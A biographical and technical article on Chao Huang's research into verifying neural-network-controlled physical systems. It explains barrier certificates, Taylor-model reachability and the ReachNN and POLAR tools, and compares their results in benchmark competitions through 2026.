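# Chao Huang and the verification of neural-network controllers

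## Who is Chao Huang, and what problem does he work on?

Chao Huang is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its model covers. He mostly studies physical systems controlled by a neural network, such as a car or a mobile robot. Since February 2024 he has been an associate professor at the University of Southampton, in its school for electronics and computing. He is best known for two lines of software, ReachNN and POLAR. Both calculate which states such a system could reach from a given range of starting states, so that an engineer can check whether any of them are dangerous.

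### Career

On his own site, Huang lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and applied mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, both from Nanjing University, and a visit to Aalborg University in Denmark to work with the verification researcher Kim G. Larsen. The site gives no thesis title or degree years, but *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, dates the doctorate to 2018 in its author notes. His publications suggest what he worked on as a student. The earliest papers on the University of Liverpool's list for him, from 2015, deal with the reliability of device drivers and with test cases for train control systems. By 2017 he was writing about how to steer several robots at once and how to prove that a moving system never enters a dangerous state.

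The proofs in those student papers use barrier certificates to show that hybrid systems are safe. Hybrid systems move continuously but also switch abruptly between modes, as a heated room does when its thermostat turns on the heat. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to rise through zero as the system moves or switches. No trajectory from a starting state can then cross the level set $B = 0$ to reach an unsafe state, so finding $B$ proves the system safe without computing its trajectories. Finding $B$ is hard, and *Barrier certificates revisited* (Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in the search. A strict condition on $B$ leaves fewer certificates to find, while a looser one normally requires more computation. In *A Linear Programming Relaxation Based Approach for Generating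 Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2016) looked for polynomial certificates and encoded the conditions as linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly. In *Probabilistic safety verification of stochastic hybrid systems using barrier certificates*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) let the starting state follow a probability distribution and computed a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, however long it runs.

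Huang then moved to Northwestern University in the United States as a postdoctoral fellow with Qi Zhu. He probably arrived in 2018, when his first paper with Zhu's group appeared, and he still held the fellowship in May 2020. Much of his early work there dealt with timing. A controller in a car shares its processor with other tasks and sometimes finishes late. A "weakly-hard" constraint lets it miss at most $m$ of any $K$ consecutive deadlines, and the designer has to know whether the car is still safe with those misses. Wang, Liang and colleagues tried the idea on a pendulum hinged to a motor-driven arm, with seven other tasks on the same processor. If the controller had to meet every deadline, its control period had to be between 210 and 225 milliseconds. Tolerating some misses widened the range to at least 90 to 225 milliseconds, and the pendulum performed best at 132.

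His next post was a lectureship in computer science at the University of Liverpool. He was teaching undergraduates there by 2021, so he must have moved between May 2020 and the end of that year. In February 2024 he left for the University of Southampton, where he is an associate professor (University of Southampton, *Dr Chao Huang*). The University of Liverpool's *Dr Chao Huang*, an out-of-date profile, still lists him as a lecturer there. He is also an honorary adjunct assistant professor at Northwestern. His stated interests have shifted a little with the moves. The Liverpool profile describes work on intelligent systems "with provable guarantees", while the Southampton one highlights reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule by trial and error against a reward. He now has a grant to make reinforcement learning safer for autonomous driving.

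### Collaborators and namesakes

Qi Zhu has been Huang's most constant co-author. Zhu, now a full professor, received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2008. IEEE CEDA, a professional body for electronic design automation, lists his main interests as design automation for cyber-physical systems (physical systems run by software) and safe machine learning for them. His group, in IDEAS Lab's *Design Automation of Intelligent Systems Laboratory*, says its recent projects concern "learning-enabled" cyber-physical systems, in which at least one component was produced by machine learning. None of the paper titles on Huang's list from before he joined Zhu mentions a neural network, so his subject seems to have changed with the fellowship. The two were still publishing together in 2024, after Huang had left Liverpool.

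Wenchao Li and Jiameng Fan, both at Boston University, worked on the neural-network papers. Li had already written with Huang and Zhu on missed deadlines. Fan was first author of the 2020 paper on ReachNN\*, the successor to ReachNN, and of a 2019 paper on distilling a controller with verification in mind. Distilling a controller means training a second network to imitate it. Xin Chen, then at the University of Dayton in Ohio, wrote Flow\*, a program that bounds the behaviour of nonlinear differential equations. Flow\* handles the physical half of the problem and comes up repeatedly in this research.

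Several of the names here are easily confused. The Xin Chen who co-wrote the barrier-certificate papers was at Nanjing University, in the same laboratory as Huang, and is not the Xin Chen who wrote Flow\*. Xiaowei Huang, who also verifies neural networks and has also worked at Liverpool, is a different person from Chao Huang. Another Chao Huang, the subject of PolyU's *Brief Biosketch*, works in Hong Kong and designs steering and lane-change controllers for automated vehicles. Liverpool's publication list for the Chao Huang covered here includes, apparently by mistake, a 2016 sociology article on women's employment in urban China.

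### A neural network in the loop

Most of Huang's best-known work concerns neural-network controlled systems (NNCSs). An NNCS consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a neural network that serves as its controller. The plant follows a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $x$ collects the state variables (such as position, speed and angle) and $u$ the control inputs (such as steering and throttle). The network computes a function $\kappa$ from states to control inputs.

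At the start of each control step, which has length $\delta$, the network receives the current state $x$ and outputs $u = \kappa(x)$. That output stays constant for the whole step while the plant evolves according to the equation. The cycle then repeats with the new state. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the POLAR line, also allows for processing before and after the network. In a collision-avoidance system, for example, a module before the network might convert raw positions into relative distances, and a module after it might limit the output to what the motor can deliver.

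An NNCS follows exactly one path from an exact starting state if $f$ is Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning that there is an upper limit, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast its output changes as the state changes. But a designer rarely has one exact starting state in mind, because sensors are imprecise and the controller is supposed to work from anywhere in some region. The safety question is therefore about a set of starting states, $X_0$, and the reachable set, which is every state the system can get into from $X_0$.

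Engineers usually test such a controller by simulation. They draw, say, a thousand starting states from $X_0$, run the system from each one and look for a crash. Any crash they find shows that the modelled system is unsafe. If all thousand runs are clean, the system could still crash from one of the infinitely many other states in $X_0$, unless some further argument about how it behaves between the samples rules that out.

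A program also cannot compute the reachable set exactly, because reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems, as Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *ReachNN*. No algorithm can take any such system and any state and always finish with the right answer about whether the system reaches that state. Adding a neural network does not make this easier. A network with constant output leaves the nonlinear plant running on its own, so the NNCS problem includes the problem for nonlinear systems without a network. It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe.

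### Proof by overapproximation

Researchers get around undecidability by computing an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is proven safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the overapproximation may be too loose. Most work in the field therefore goes into making the set tighter without making it too slow to compute.

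A barrier certificate would avoid this calculation altogether, and it can cover unlimited time. Wang and colleagues note, however, that methods of that type still have trouble with large numbers of variables and general nonlinear dynamics. Most tools for NNCSs instead push a set of states forward in time, one control step after another, up to a fixed time limit:

1. Start with a set $X_i$ that contains every state the system could be in at the start of step $i$.
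2. Compute a set $U_i$ that contains every output the network could give for a state in $X_i$.
3. Follow the plant through the step from all of $X_i$, under any input in $U_i$. This gives a series of flowpipes, each of which is an overapproximation of the states reachable during one short stretch of time.
4. Use the last flowpipe to get $X_{i+1}$, the set for the start of the next step, and go round again.

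Together, the flowpipes cover everything the system can do within the time limit. This guarantee depends on steps 2 and 3 both being sound. If $U_i$ leaves out even one output that the network could produce, the proof fails.

Researchers had already built many programs that bound the output range of a neural network. Using them for step 2 loses information, because a range gives the possible outputs but not which output goes with which state. In a toy example of the problem, the plant has one state variable and the equation $\dot{x} = u$, the control step is half a second, and the network computes exactly $u = -x$. Each step halves the state, since $x$ becomes $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$. If the system starts anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, it is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ after one step and within about 0.03 of zero after five.

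Suppose the verifier keeps only the ranges of $x$ and $u$, both correctly computed as $-1$ to $1$. It no longer records that $u$ is negative whenever $x$ is positive, so it must allow for $x = 1$ together with $u = 1$, a combination that never occurs. Its bound after one step is therefore $-1.5$ to $1.5$. The range grows by half again at each step, and after five steps the verifier can guarantee only that $x$ lies between about $-7.6$ and $7.6$. The real system has almost come to rest by then, but the computed bounds make it look unstable. A better range analysis of the network would not help, because the first range was already exact. Cutting $X_0$ into small pieces does help, but the number of pieces multiplies with each additional state variable.

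What the verifier needs is a bound that keeps $u$ as a function of $x$. The usual tool is the Taylor model, which is a polynomial $p$ plus an error interval $I$, called the remainder. Together they contain a function's values everywhere on a given domain $D$:

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for all } x \in D.$$

For instance, when $x$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, $\sin x$ is always within 0.0003 of $x - x^3/6$. The polynomial captures nearly all of how the output depends on the input, and the remainder covers the rest. Despite the name, any polynomial with a guaranteed remainder will do, not just a Taylor expansion, and ReachNN makes use of that freedom.

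Programs can add and multiply Taylor models and feed one into another, so a verifier can carry the formula from step to step. In the toy system, if the network's output is known only to be within 0.05 of $-x$, the state after one step is $0.5x_0$, give or take 0.025, where $x_0$ is the starting state. The main term shrinks as it should because the formula keeps the link between state and action. After five steps the bound is about $-0.36$ to $0.36$. This is far better than 7.6, though still about ten times wider than the range for an exact $-x$ network, and nearly all of the excess comes from the remainder. A small remainder at the start matters a great deal because the remainder is itself only an interval, and in this simple form of the arithmetic errors accumulate inside it just as they did before.

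Wang and colleagues divide the existing tools along these lines. Most of them, including NNV, CORA and JuliaReach, bound ranges, while POLAR-Express and the competing tool Verisig 2.0 carry functions through the whole loop. The range-based approach can reuse well-engineered programs for the network and for the plant, its correctness follows from theirs, and it often performs well on simple cases. It works less well when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Carrying functions handles both cases better, but the polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation.

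When Huang and his co-authors began working on this problem in 2019, Flow\* could already produce Taylor-model flowpipes for a nonlinear plant, but only partial solutions existed for the network. The methods that kept the link between state and action each worked only for certain activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions a network applies inside its layers, and none could handle a controller that mixed several kinds.

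## How did ReachNN check a controller of almost any kind?

In 2019, Sherlock and the first version of Verisig came closest to what Huang's group wanted, but each relied on a special property of the activation function. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) describes Sherlock's method, which fits a polynomial to the network by regression, then solves an optimisation problem to find how far the network can differ from that polynomial. The optimisation needs a network made of linear pieces, meaning one that uses ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Verisig needed smooth activation functions. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh satisfy simple differential equations, so Verisig rewrote each neuron as a differential equation and analysed the network and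 plant together as one hybrid system. This method doesn't work for ReLU because the function has a corner at zero.

Neither tool could therefore handle a controller with ReLU in its hidden layers and tanh at its output, which keeps a steering command between $-1$ and $1$. ReachNN, developed by Huang and colleagues, needs only a Lipschitz constant for the network, and any ordinary feedforward network built from these functions has one, even if it mixes them. Xin Chen worked on both Sherlock and ReachNN, and the two tools share the same outer loop. The new part of ReachNN was its method for approximating the network.

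### From network to polynomial

At each control step, ReachNN does the following:

1. Draw a box around all the states the system could now be in.
2. Evaluate the network at a grid of points in the box and build a Bernstein polynomial $P$ from the results.
3. Find a number $\bar\varepsilon$ such that the network's output is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of $P(x)$ everywhere in the box.
4. Tell Flow\* that the control input is $P(x)$ plus an unknown error between $-\bar\varepsilon$ and $\bar\varepsilon$. Flow\* does the rest.

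The box only sets the region on which $P$ has to be accurate. Flow\* then applies $P$ to the Taylor model of the current states, so it keeps track of how the action depends on the state.

For a network $\kappa$ with one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $d$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \kappa\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\binom{d}{k}\,x^k(1-x)^{d-k}.$$

The factors that multiply the network's values always add up to 1, so $P(x)$ is a weighted average of the network's outputs at $d+1$ evenly spaced points, with weights that depend on $x$. With more inputs, the points form a grid. The formula uses no derivatives, so it also works for functions with corners. For example, $|x - 0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5, where it has no Taylor expansion. Its values at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which give the degree-2 polynomial $x^2 - x + 0.5$. Between 0 and 1, this polynomial is never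 off by more than 0.25, and a higher degree brings it closer.

### Two bounds on the error

The proof depends on $\bar\varepsilon$, which ReachNN can get in two ways. Both start from a Lipschitz constant $L$, which ReachNN finds by multiplying the bounds for each layer. For a ReLU or tanh layer with weight matrix $W$, the bound is the norm $\|W\|$, and for a sigmoid layer it is a quarter of that. ReachNN lowers these bounds where it can by working out which inputs each neuron could receive from the current box. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives only negative inputs has a constant output, so it adds nothing to its layer's bound.

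The theoretical bound comes from an older theorem about Bernstein polynomials. If the network has $m$ inputs, the box runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$ along input $j$, and $d_j$ is the degree in that input, then

$$\bar\varepsilon_t = \frac{L}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{d_j}}\;\max_j\,(u_j - l_j).$$

This takes almost no computation but is usually far too pessimistic. For the sampled bound, ReachNN cuts the box into a grid of cells, with $p_j$ slices along input $j$, and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre $c_k$ of each cell:

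$$\bar\varepsilon_s = \max_k\,|P(c_k) - \kappa(c_k)| \;+\; L\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{u_j - l_j}{p_j}\right)^2}.$$

The first term is the largest error at any centre. The second, $L$ times the diagonal of a cell, limits how much larger the error can be elsewhere in the cell. Every point in a cell lies within half a diagonal of the centre, so the network's output there differs from its output at the centre by at most $L$ times half a diagonal. The same limit holds for the polynomial, because a Bernstein polynomial keeps the Lipschitz constant of the function it approximates, by another theorem that Huang and colleagues cite. The error at any point therefore exceeds the error at the centre by at most $L$ times the full diagonal. This lets checks at the centres prove a bound for the whole cell, whereas plain simulation doesn't limit what happens between samples.

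Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $L = 10$, the network has two inputs, the box is 0.1 wide in each direction and the polynomial has degree 3 in each input. The theoretical bound is then about 0.41. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a polynomial of degree 5,000 in each input, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the degree. Reducing the second term of the sampled bound to 0.01 takes 142 slices per input, or about 20,000 sample points, which is manageable. With four inputs it takes 200 slices per input, or 1.6 billion points, and ReachNN has to repeat the work at every control step.

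The polynomial itself can also fit badly, and more samples do not improve the fit. *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes an oscillator controller for which a single degree-3 polynomial left a large error. The remedy was to split the box and fit a separate low-degree polynomial on each piece, but the resulting system switches between pieces.

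### What it could prove, and how slowly

Huang and colleagues first tried ReachNN on a two-variable system whose controller mixed ReLU and tanh. They wanted to prove that the system ends up inside a small goal region after 35 control steps. This is stricter than proving that it avoids a danger zone, since the whole overapproximation has to fit inside the goal. When they passed only the network's output range to Flow\*, the flowpipes grew uncontrollably within 25 steps. With ReachNN's polynomials, the flowpipes stayed narrow enough for a proof.

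The main experiment covered six systems with two to four state variables, each with four controllers: one ReLU, one sigmoid, one tanh and one mixed. The networks had three or four layers, with 20 or 100 neurons in each hidden layer. ReachNN proved that the system reached its goal in 16 of the 24 cases.

| Controller | ReachNN | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not applicable |
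| Sigmoid | 4 of 6 | not applicable | 3 of 6 |
| Tanh | 2 of 6 | not applicable | 3 of 6 |
| Mixed | 4 of 6 | not applicable | not applicable |

ReachNN's advantage was the range of controllers it could handle. It only matched Sherlock on ReLU controllers, and on the twelve smooth ones it tied with Verisig at six proofs each, though not the same six. ReachNN failed eight times in all, reporting five cases as "Unknown" and three as "No". A "No" means only that the system had not reached the goal by the last step computed, which doesn't rule out reaching it later. In two of the three "No" cases the analysis stopped at step 7, and Verisig proved in about 35 seconds that both systems were in the goal region at step 10.

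ReachNN was also slow. On the first ReLU case it took 3,184 seconds, compared with 41 for Sherlock. Across all six ReLU cases it took between 7 and 457 times as long as Sherlock. Its longest run lasted nine hours and ended without a proof.

Huang and his co-authors put this down to the number of samples. ReachNN uses only $L$ and the network's outputs at the sample points, so it has to allow for the worst behaviour that $L$ permits. On the starting box of the second system, dense sampling showed actual errors of around $10^{-4}$ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers and $10^{-12}$ for the ReLU one, far below the reported bounds of between 0.009 and 0.02. The ReLU network was probably linear on that small box, and a Bernstein polynomial reproduces a linear function exactly, but ReachNN had no way to use this.

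### Changing the controller to suit the proof

Since both bounds are proportional to $L$, a network with a smaller $L$ is easier to verify. In the ReachNN paper, the researchers tested this idea on a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The original controller had a computed Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and the error estimate grew too large to be useful by the tenth of 25 control steps. The researchers then trained a new network to copy the original's outputs, with a penalty for a large Lipschitz constant. The new network had a bound of 14.7 and steered the cart in much the same way, and ReachNN's flowpipes for it were far tighter.

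Later in 2019, Fan, Huang and colleagues developed this into a general procedure in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. It does not need the original training data, because the new network learns by querying the old one. At each update, the procedure computes one change to the weights that would reduce the copying error and another that would lower $L$. If the two changes are compatible, it moves in a direction between them. If they conflict, it reduces the copying error first and turns to $L$ once that error is small enough. The researchers preferred this to adding a penalty, because the right weight for a penalty is hard to find.

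They tested it on a simulated car that had to drive down a corridor, pass a square obstacle and reach a target by the 40th step. The original controller always succeeded in simulation, but its Lipschitz constant was 244.3, and ReachNN ran for 13 hours before the computed flowpipes hit the avoid region at step 15. With a copy whose constant was 100, ReachNN got as far as step 34. It verified a copy with a constant of 13.1 in 4,657 seconds.

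The proof applies only to the copy, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the new controller. The copy may also behave differently in ways that matter. The one that passed turned more slowly than the original and drove closer to the obstacle. A small constant doesn't help every tool equally. Fan and colleagues found that Verisig got further with smaller constants but still could not finish the car task. On a simpler system, Sherlock took six seconds whether the constant was 8 or 94.

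### ReachNN\*

Huang and colleagues released a rebuilt version, ReachNN\*, in 2020, with Huang and Jiameng Fan contributing equally. It kept the same mathematics but moved the sampling to a graphics processor (GPU), which suits the job because the same calculation runs at every sample point. It also included distillation as an option for controllers that were hard to verify.

The reported speed-up was between 7 and 422 times. The time for the first ReLU case fell from 3,184 seconds to 26, which is less than Sherlock had needed, though Sherlock ran without a GPU. The largest gains, of 422 and 334 times, are less useful than they look because they came from runs that ended in "No" both before and after. The two slowest successful proofs in the published table became only seven times faster and still took about 20 minutes each.

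Distillation made more difference to what the tool could prove, turning the "Unknown" results for the tanh controllers of the first two systems into proofs. In another test, the mixed controller from the first system had to reach its goal while avoiding an obstacle. ReachNN\* ran for 12,718 seconds on the original network without an answer, then verified a distilled copy in 103 seconds. These times exclude the distillation itself, which took about four minutes per network on average.

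*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, including Fan and Huang, 2020) describes a friendly competition that tested ReachNN\* and three other tools on a shared set of benchmarks, which ReachNN\*'s developers had not chosen alone. ReachNN\* did best on a cart attached to a spring and steadied by a rotating weight, with a controller that mixed ReLU and tanh. It verified this system in 1,583 seconds, while the result from NNV, a range-based tool, was inconclusive. For an adaptive cruise control and a second controller on the same cart, ReachNN\* succeeded only after replacing the network with a distilled one. Another tool, VenMAS, proved the original cruise controller safe in 29 seconds, but only for a simplified, discrete-time version of the system.

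ReachNN\* produced no result on several other problems. It supported only networks with a single output, so it could not handle a car model with two control inputs. It also could not handle an aircraft collision-avoidance system that runs in discrete time. On a 12-variable aeroplane model, Flow\* ran out of memory. A polynomial of degree 2 in each of 12 variables can have more than 500,000 terms, and one of degree 3 in each can have nearly 17 million. Even the four-variable system from the original experiments needs at least 8 GB of memory, according to Huang and colleagues' code page.

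The timings in these papers are now mainly of historical interest. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to ten times for tools that had taken part before, including NNV on the cart with mixed controllers. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) lists polynomial approximation, the method ReachNN uses, among several recent approaches that have to trade computing time against looseness. ReachNN faces this trade-off when it computes the sampled bound. A GPU processes the grid faster and distillation allows a coarser one, but the number of grid points still multiplies with each network input.

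## How did POLAR make the proofs faster and tighter?

POLAR, the next tool from Huang and his co-authors, works through the network one layer at a time, so it doesn't need ReachNN's large grids of samples. Huang, Fan and colleagues introduced the method in *POLAR* (2021), while Huang was at Liverpool. A faster version, POLAR-Express, followed in 2023.

### One layer at a time

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. The weighted sum is easy for Taylor models, because sums and multiples of polynomials are still polynomials. Only the activation function needs approximating, and it has just one input.

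At each control step, POLAR starts with a Taylor model of the current state and treats each layer as follows:

1. Combine the incoming Taylor models using the layer's weights, which gives a Taylor model of each neuron's total.
2. Find an interval $[a, b]$ that contains each total.
3. Approximate the activation function on that interval by a polynomial with a guaranteed remainder.
4. Substitute the Taylor model from step 1 into this polynomial and pass the result to the next layer.

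The last layer gives a Taylor model of the control input, which POLAR feeds into flowpipe calculations built on Flow\*. The variables in all these polynomials are the coordinates of the system's starting state, which preserves the link between state and action from one control step to the next.

POLAR can still bound an approximation error by sampling, but it applies ReachNN's formula to a single activation function, which has only one input. The Lipschitz constant of ReLU or tanh is at most 1, whereas the bound on a whole network's constant could be in the hundreds. On an interval of width 1, a hundred samples reduce the margin added to cover points between samples to 0.01, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

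POLAR's polynomials are also smaller than ReachNN's. POLAR limits the total degree of each term and moves higher-degree terms into the remainder, so a model of order 4 in 12 variables has at most 1,820 terms, while ReachNN's could have hundreds of thousands.

Other researchers had already passed Taylor models through a network in this way. Verisig 2.0 used only Taylor expansions of the activation functions, so it could not handle ReLU. Its remainders could also grow very quickly from layer to layer, and once the remainder is much larger than the polynomial, a Taylor model is no more informative than a plain range. POLAR's techniques address both problems.

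### A polynomial for each neuron

For a smooth activation function, POLAR can either take a Taylor expansion around the middle of $[a, b]$ and use the function's derivatives to bound the error, or build a Bernstein polynomial from the function's values. The Taylor expansion usually has the smaller remainder on a narrow interval, while the Bernstein polynomial becomes more useful as the interval widens.

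POLAR tries substituting the incoming Taylor model into each of the two polynomials and keeps the result with the narrower remainder. The incoming model already contains an error, and the substitution in step 4 multiplies that error by the polynomial's coefficients. A polynomial that fits the activation function slightly worse can therefore give a tighter final result, and Huang and colleagues give an example with the sigmoid function.

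POLAR uses a better method for ReLU. If $[a, b]$ lies on one side of zero, ReLU is $x$ or 0 throughout, so POLAR uses that formula with no error. If zero lies inside the interval, POLAR uses the fact that ReLU is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. A Bernstein polynomial $p$ of a convex function never falls below the function. The gap between $p$ and ReLU grows until $x = 0$ and shrinks afterwards, so it is never larger than $p(0)$.

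For example, on $[-1, 1]$ at order 2, the Bernstein polynomial uses ReLU's values at $-1$, 0 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 1. Only the last value contributes, which gives

$$p(x) = \left(\frac{x+1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad p(0) = 0.25.$$

ReLU therefore lies between $p(x) - 0.25$ and $p(x)$. Centring the error gives a Taylor model with polynomial $p(x) - 0.125$ and remainder $\pm 0.125$. The sampling formula centres its error interval on $p$, so its remainder is at least $\pm 0.25$ however many samples it uses. The new bound is at least twice as tight and takes one evaluation of $p$. Raising the order reduces the remainder slowly, to about $\pm 0.094$ at order 4.

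The group added this bound in 2022, when it entered POLAR in a competition. In their paper on POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues report that the bound cut the time for one three-variable system with a ReLU controller from 7.1 seconds to 1.8 and produced tighter flowpipes.

### Keeping errors as matrix products

Even with good polynomials, errors build up as they pass through the layers, partly because interval arithmetic stores them as boxes. Suppose a calculation rotates a square by 45 degrees. The result is a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original square. If the program draws a new box after every rotation, after eight rotations the box is 16 times too wide, even though the square is back where it started. This is called the wrapping effect. A program can avoid it by multiplying the eight rotation matrices first and applying the product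 to the original square.

POLAR does much the same with its remainders. Let $I$ be the error interval entering a layer, $W$ the layer's weight matrix and $Q$ the matrix of linear coefficients in its activation polynomials. The linear part of the layer turns the error into $QWI$. POLAR stores $I$ and the product $QW$ separately, without working out a box. After $i$ layers, the error that entered the first one has become

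$$Q_i W_i \cdots Q_1 W_1 I,$$

and each layer's own new error has a similar product. POLAR converts these "symbolic remainders" to a box only when it reaches the end of the network. It still has to use boxes inside the nonlinear terms. The extra bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of layers, which is affordable for the shallow networks that usually serve as controllers. The technique comes from earlier work on differential equations by Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan.

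### What POLAR could prove

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on 28 cases: the six systems from the ReachNN experiments with four controllers each, and four larger problems with six or twelve state variables. POLAR settled all of them and was on average 8 times faster than the next most efficient tool, and up to 71 times faster.

A few large gains raise that average. In the 24 cases that another tool also solved, the median gain was between threefold and fourfold. The figure of 71 comes from a comparison with ReachNN\*, which ran out of memory on that problem and had to be run on a different machine.

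The larger systems are better evidence of progress. One is a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, which has 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its position and velocity along each axis can start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, and it has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06. POLAR took 1,271 seconds to verify this over 50 control steps. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its remainders reached $10^{15}$. NNV ran out of memory on the first step.

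The researchers also ran the quadrotor with parts of POLAR switched off. For Taylor models of order 4, the table gives the computing time and the width of the final remainder for altitude. The radius is how far each uncertain variable can start from zero.

| Radius of starting set | Taylor only | With Bernstein option | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0016 (431 s) | 0.0015 (427 s) | 0.00019 (304 s) | 0.00019 (304 s) |
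| 0.2 | 0.0050 (761 s) | 0.0047 (728 s) | 0.00092 (403 s) | 0.00081 (396 s) |
| 0.4 | not completed | not completed | not completed | 0.037 (1,271 s) |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. They also save time overall, because tighter sets make the later steps easier. The Bernstein option adds little on the smaller starting sets, but POLAR needed both techniques to finish on the largest, even though it used a Bernstein polynomial for only about 3% of the neurons. The experiment does not measure the ReLU bound, because the quadrotor's controller uses sigmoid functions.

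The table also shows the effect of a larger starting set. Doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the full version's running time by about a third, and doubling it again to 0.4 more than tripled the time. At 0.4, the remainder was nearly a third as wide as the target range for altitude. Larger networks were less of a problem. With a starting radius of 0.05, POLAR verified quadrotor controllers with two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and its running time scaled well.

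### POLAR-Express and its competitors

POLAR-Express can process the neurons of a layer in parallel on several processor cores. Verifying the quadrotor took 529 seconds with 12 threads, compared with 1,007 on a single thread. On small problems, coordinating the threads often took more time than it saved.

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives: Verisig 2.0, NNV, CORA, JuliaReach, RINO, and a combination of Flow\* with α,β-CROWN, a leading program for bounding network outputs. POLAR-Express settled all 30 cases, proving the required property in 26 and disproving it in four. CORA came closest, settling 25. The combination with α,β-CROWN settled only two, because it passed only output ranges to Flow\*.

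In one case, a quadrotor had to stay close to a moving planned path, and a neural network controlled it by choosing from a fixed list of actions. POLAR-Express verified the system in 13.1 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 961.4 seconds. The α,β-CROWN combination ran for three hours without an answer, and the other tools could not handle the problem.

POLAR-Express was not always the fastest. On a six-variable problem of controlling a rigid body's orientation, CORA took 1.9 seconds and POLAR-Express took 8.6. CORA and JuliaReach were both faster than POLAR-Express on a spacecraft-docking problem. JuliaReach's times included the slow first run that its default timing leaves out, so it looks worse on short problems than it would in repeated use.

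Wang and colleagues also reported that CORA's results were unsound in places. On the 12-variable quadrotor, some simulated trajectories left the set that CORA had computed, which should be impossible for an overapproximation. On another system, both CORA's sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. The problem may have been set up differently in CORA in that case, since a fault in the set calculation alone would not change a simulation.

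CORA's developers had already reported a proof for the same quadrotor task a year earlier. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes that year's edition of the friendly competition that ReachNN\* had entered in 2020. Each team ran its own tool on its own computer, which avoided the risk of a competitor choosing poor settings for it. CORA's team used a more accurate approximation for the first nonlinear layer and verified the quadrotor in 3,943 seconds, whereas POLAR took 647. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each uncertain variable, and NNV did not succeed.

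CORA did better elsewhere in the 2022 competition. For a ReLU controller on the cart with a rotating weight, CORA took 11 seconds, while POLAR had to divide the starting set into 36 boxes and took 502 seconds. With smaller controllers on the same cart, POLAR finished in under half a second and CORA took about 12 seconds. Hardware differences are too small to explain these gaps, so the best tool depended on the problem.

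### The state of the field in 2026

POLAR's developers are not listed as authors on the competition's reports after 2022, so they have probably not entered the competition since. The 2026 edition had four tools: CORA, JuliaReach and two newer programs, CROWN-Reach and immrax (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). All four ran on the same server.

CORA now verifies the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, less than a hundredth of its 2022 time. A change of computer is unlikely to explain most of that difference. POLAR-Express took 529 seconds, but on a different machine, and the 2026 results include no direct comparison of the two. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds after dividing the starting set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach still could not verify the full starting set. On a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach produced a proof in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825,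 while CORA's result was inconclusive.

CROWN-Reach builds on the same family of network verifiers as the α,β-CROWN combination that did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests, and both use Flow\* for the plant. However, CROWN-Reach passes Flow\* linear functions that bound the network's output, while the earlier combination passed only a range. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 cases listed for it. Part of that success comes from dividing up the starting sets, but the result is consistent with the argument for passing functions instead of ranges.

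Spacecraft docking remains unsolved in the competition. The spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, and this nonlinear rule is hard to check. POLAR-Express verified a much easier version, in which each position coordinate could vary by 2 units and the starting velocity was fixed. The competition allows 36 units and a range of velocities. Balancing a pole on a cart is also difficult, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

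These proofs also cover only a fixed period, such as five seconds of flight for the quadrotor. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest extending them by checking whether the computed sets eventually stop reaching new states, or by using barrier certificates, the subject of Huang's early work. None of the tools in the 2022 competition did either.

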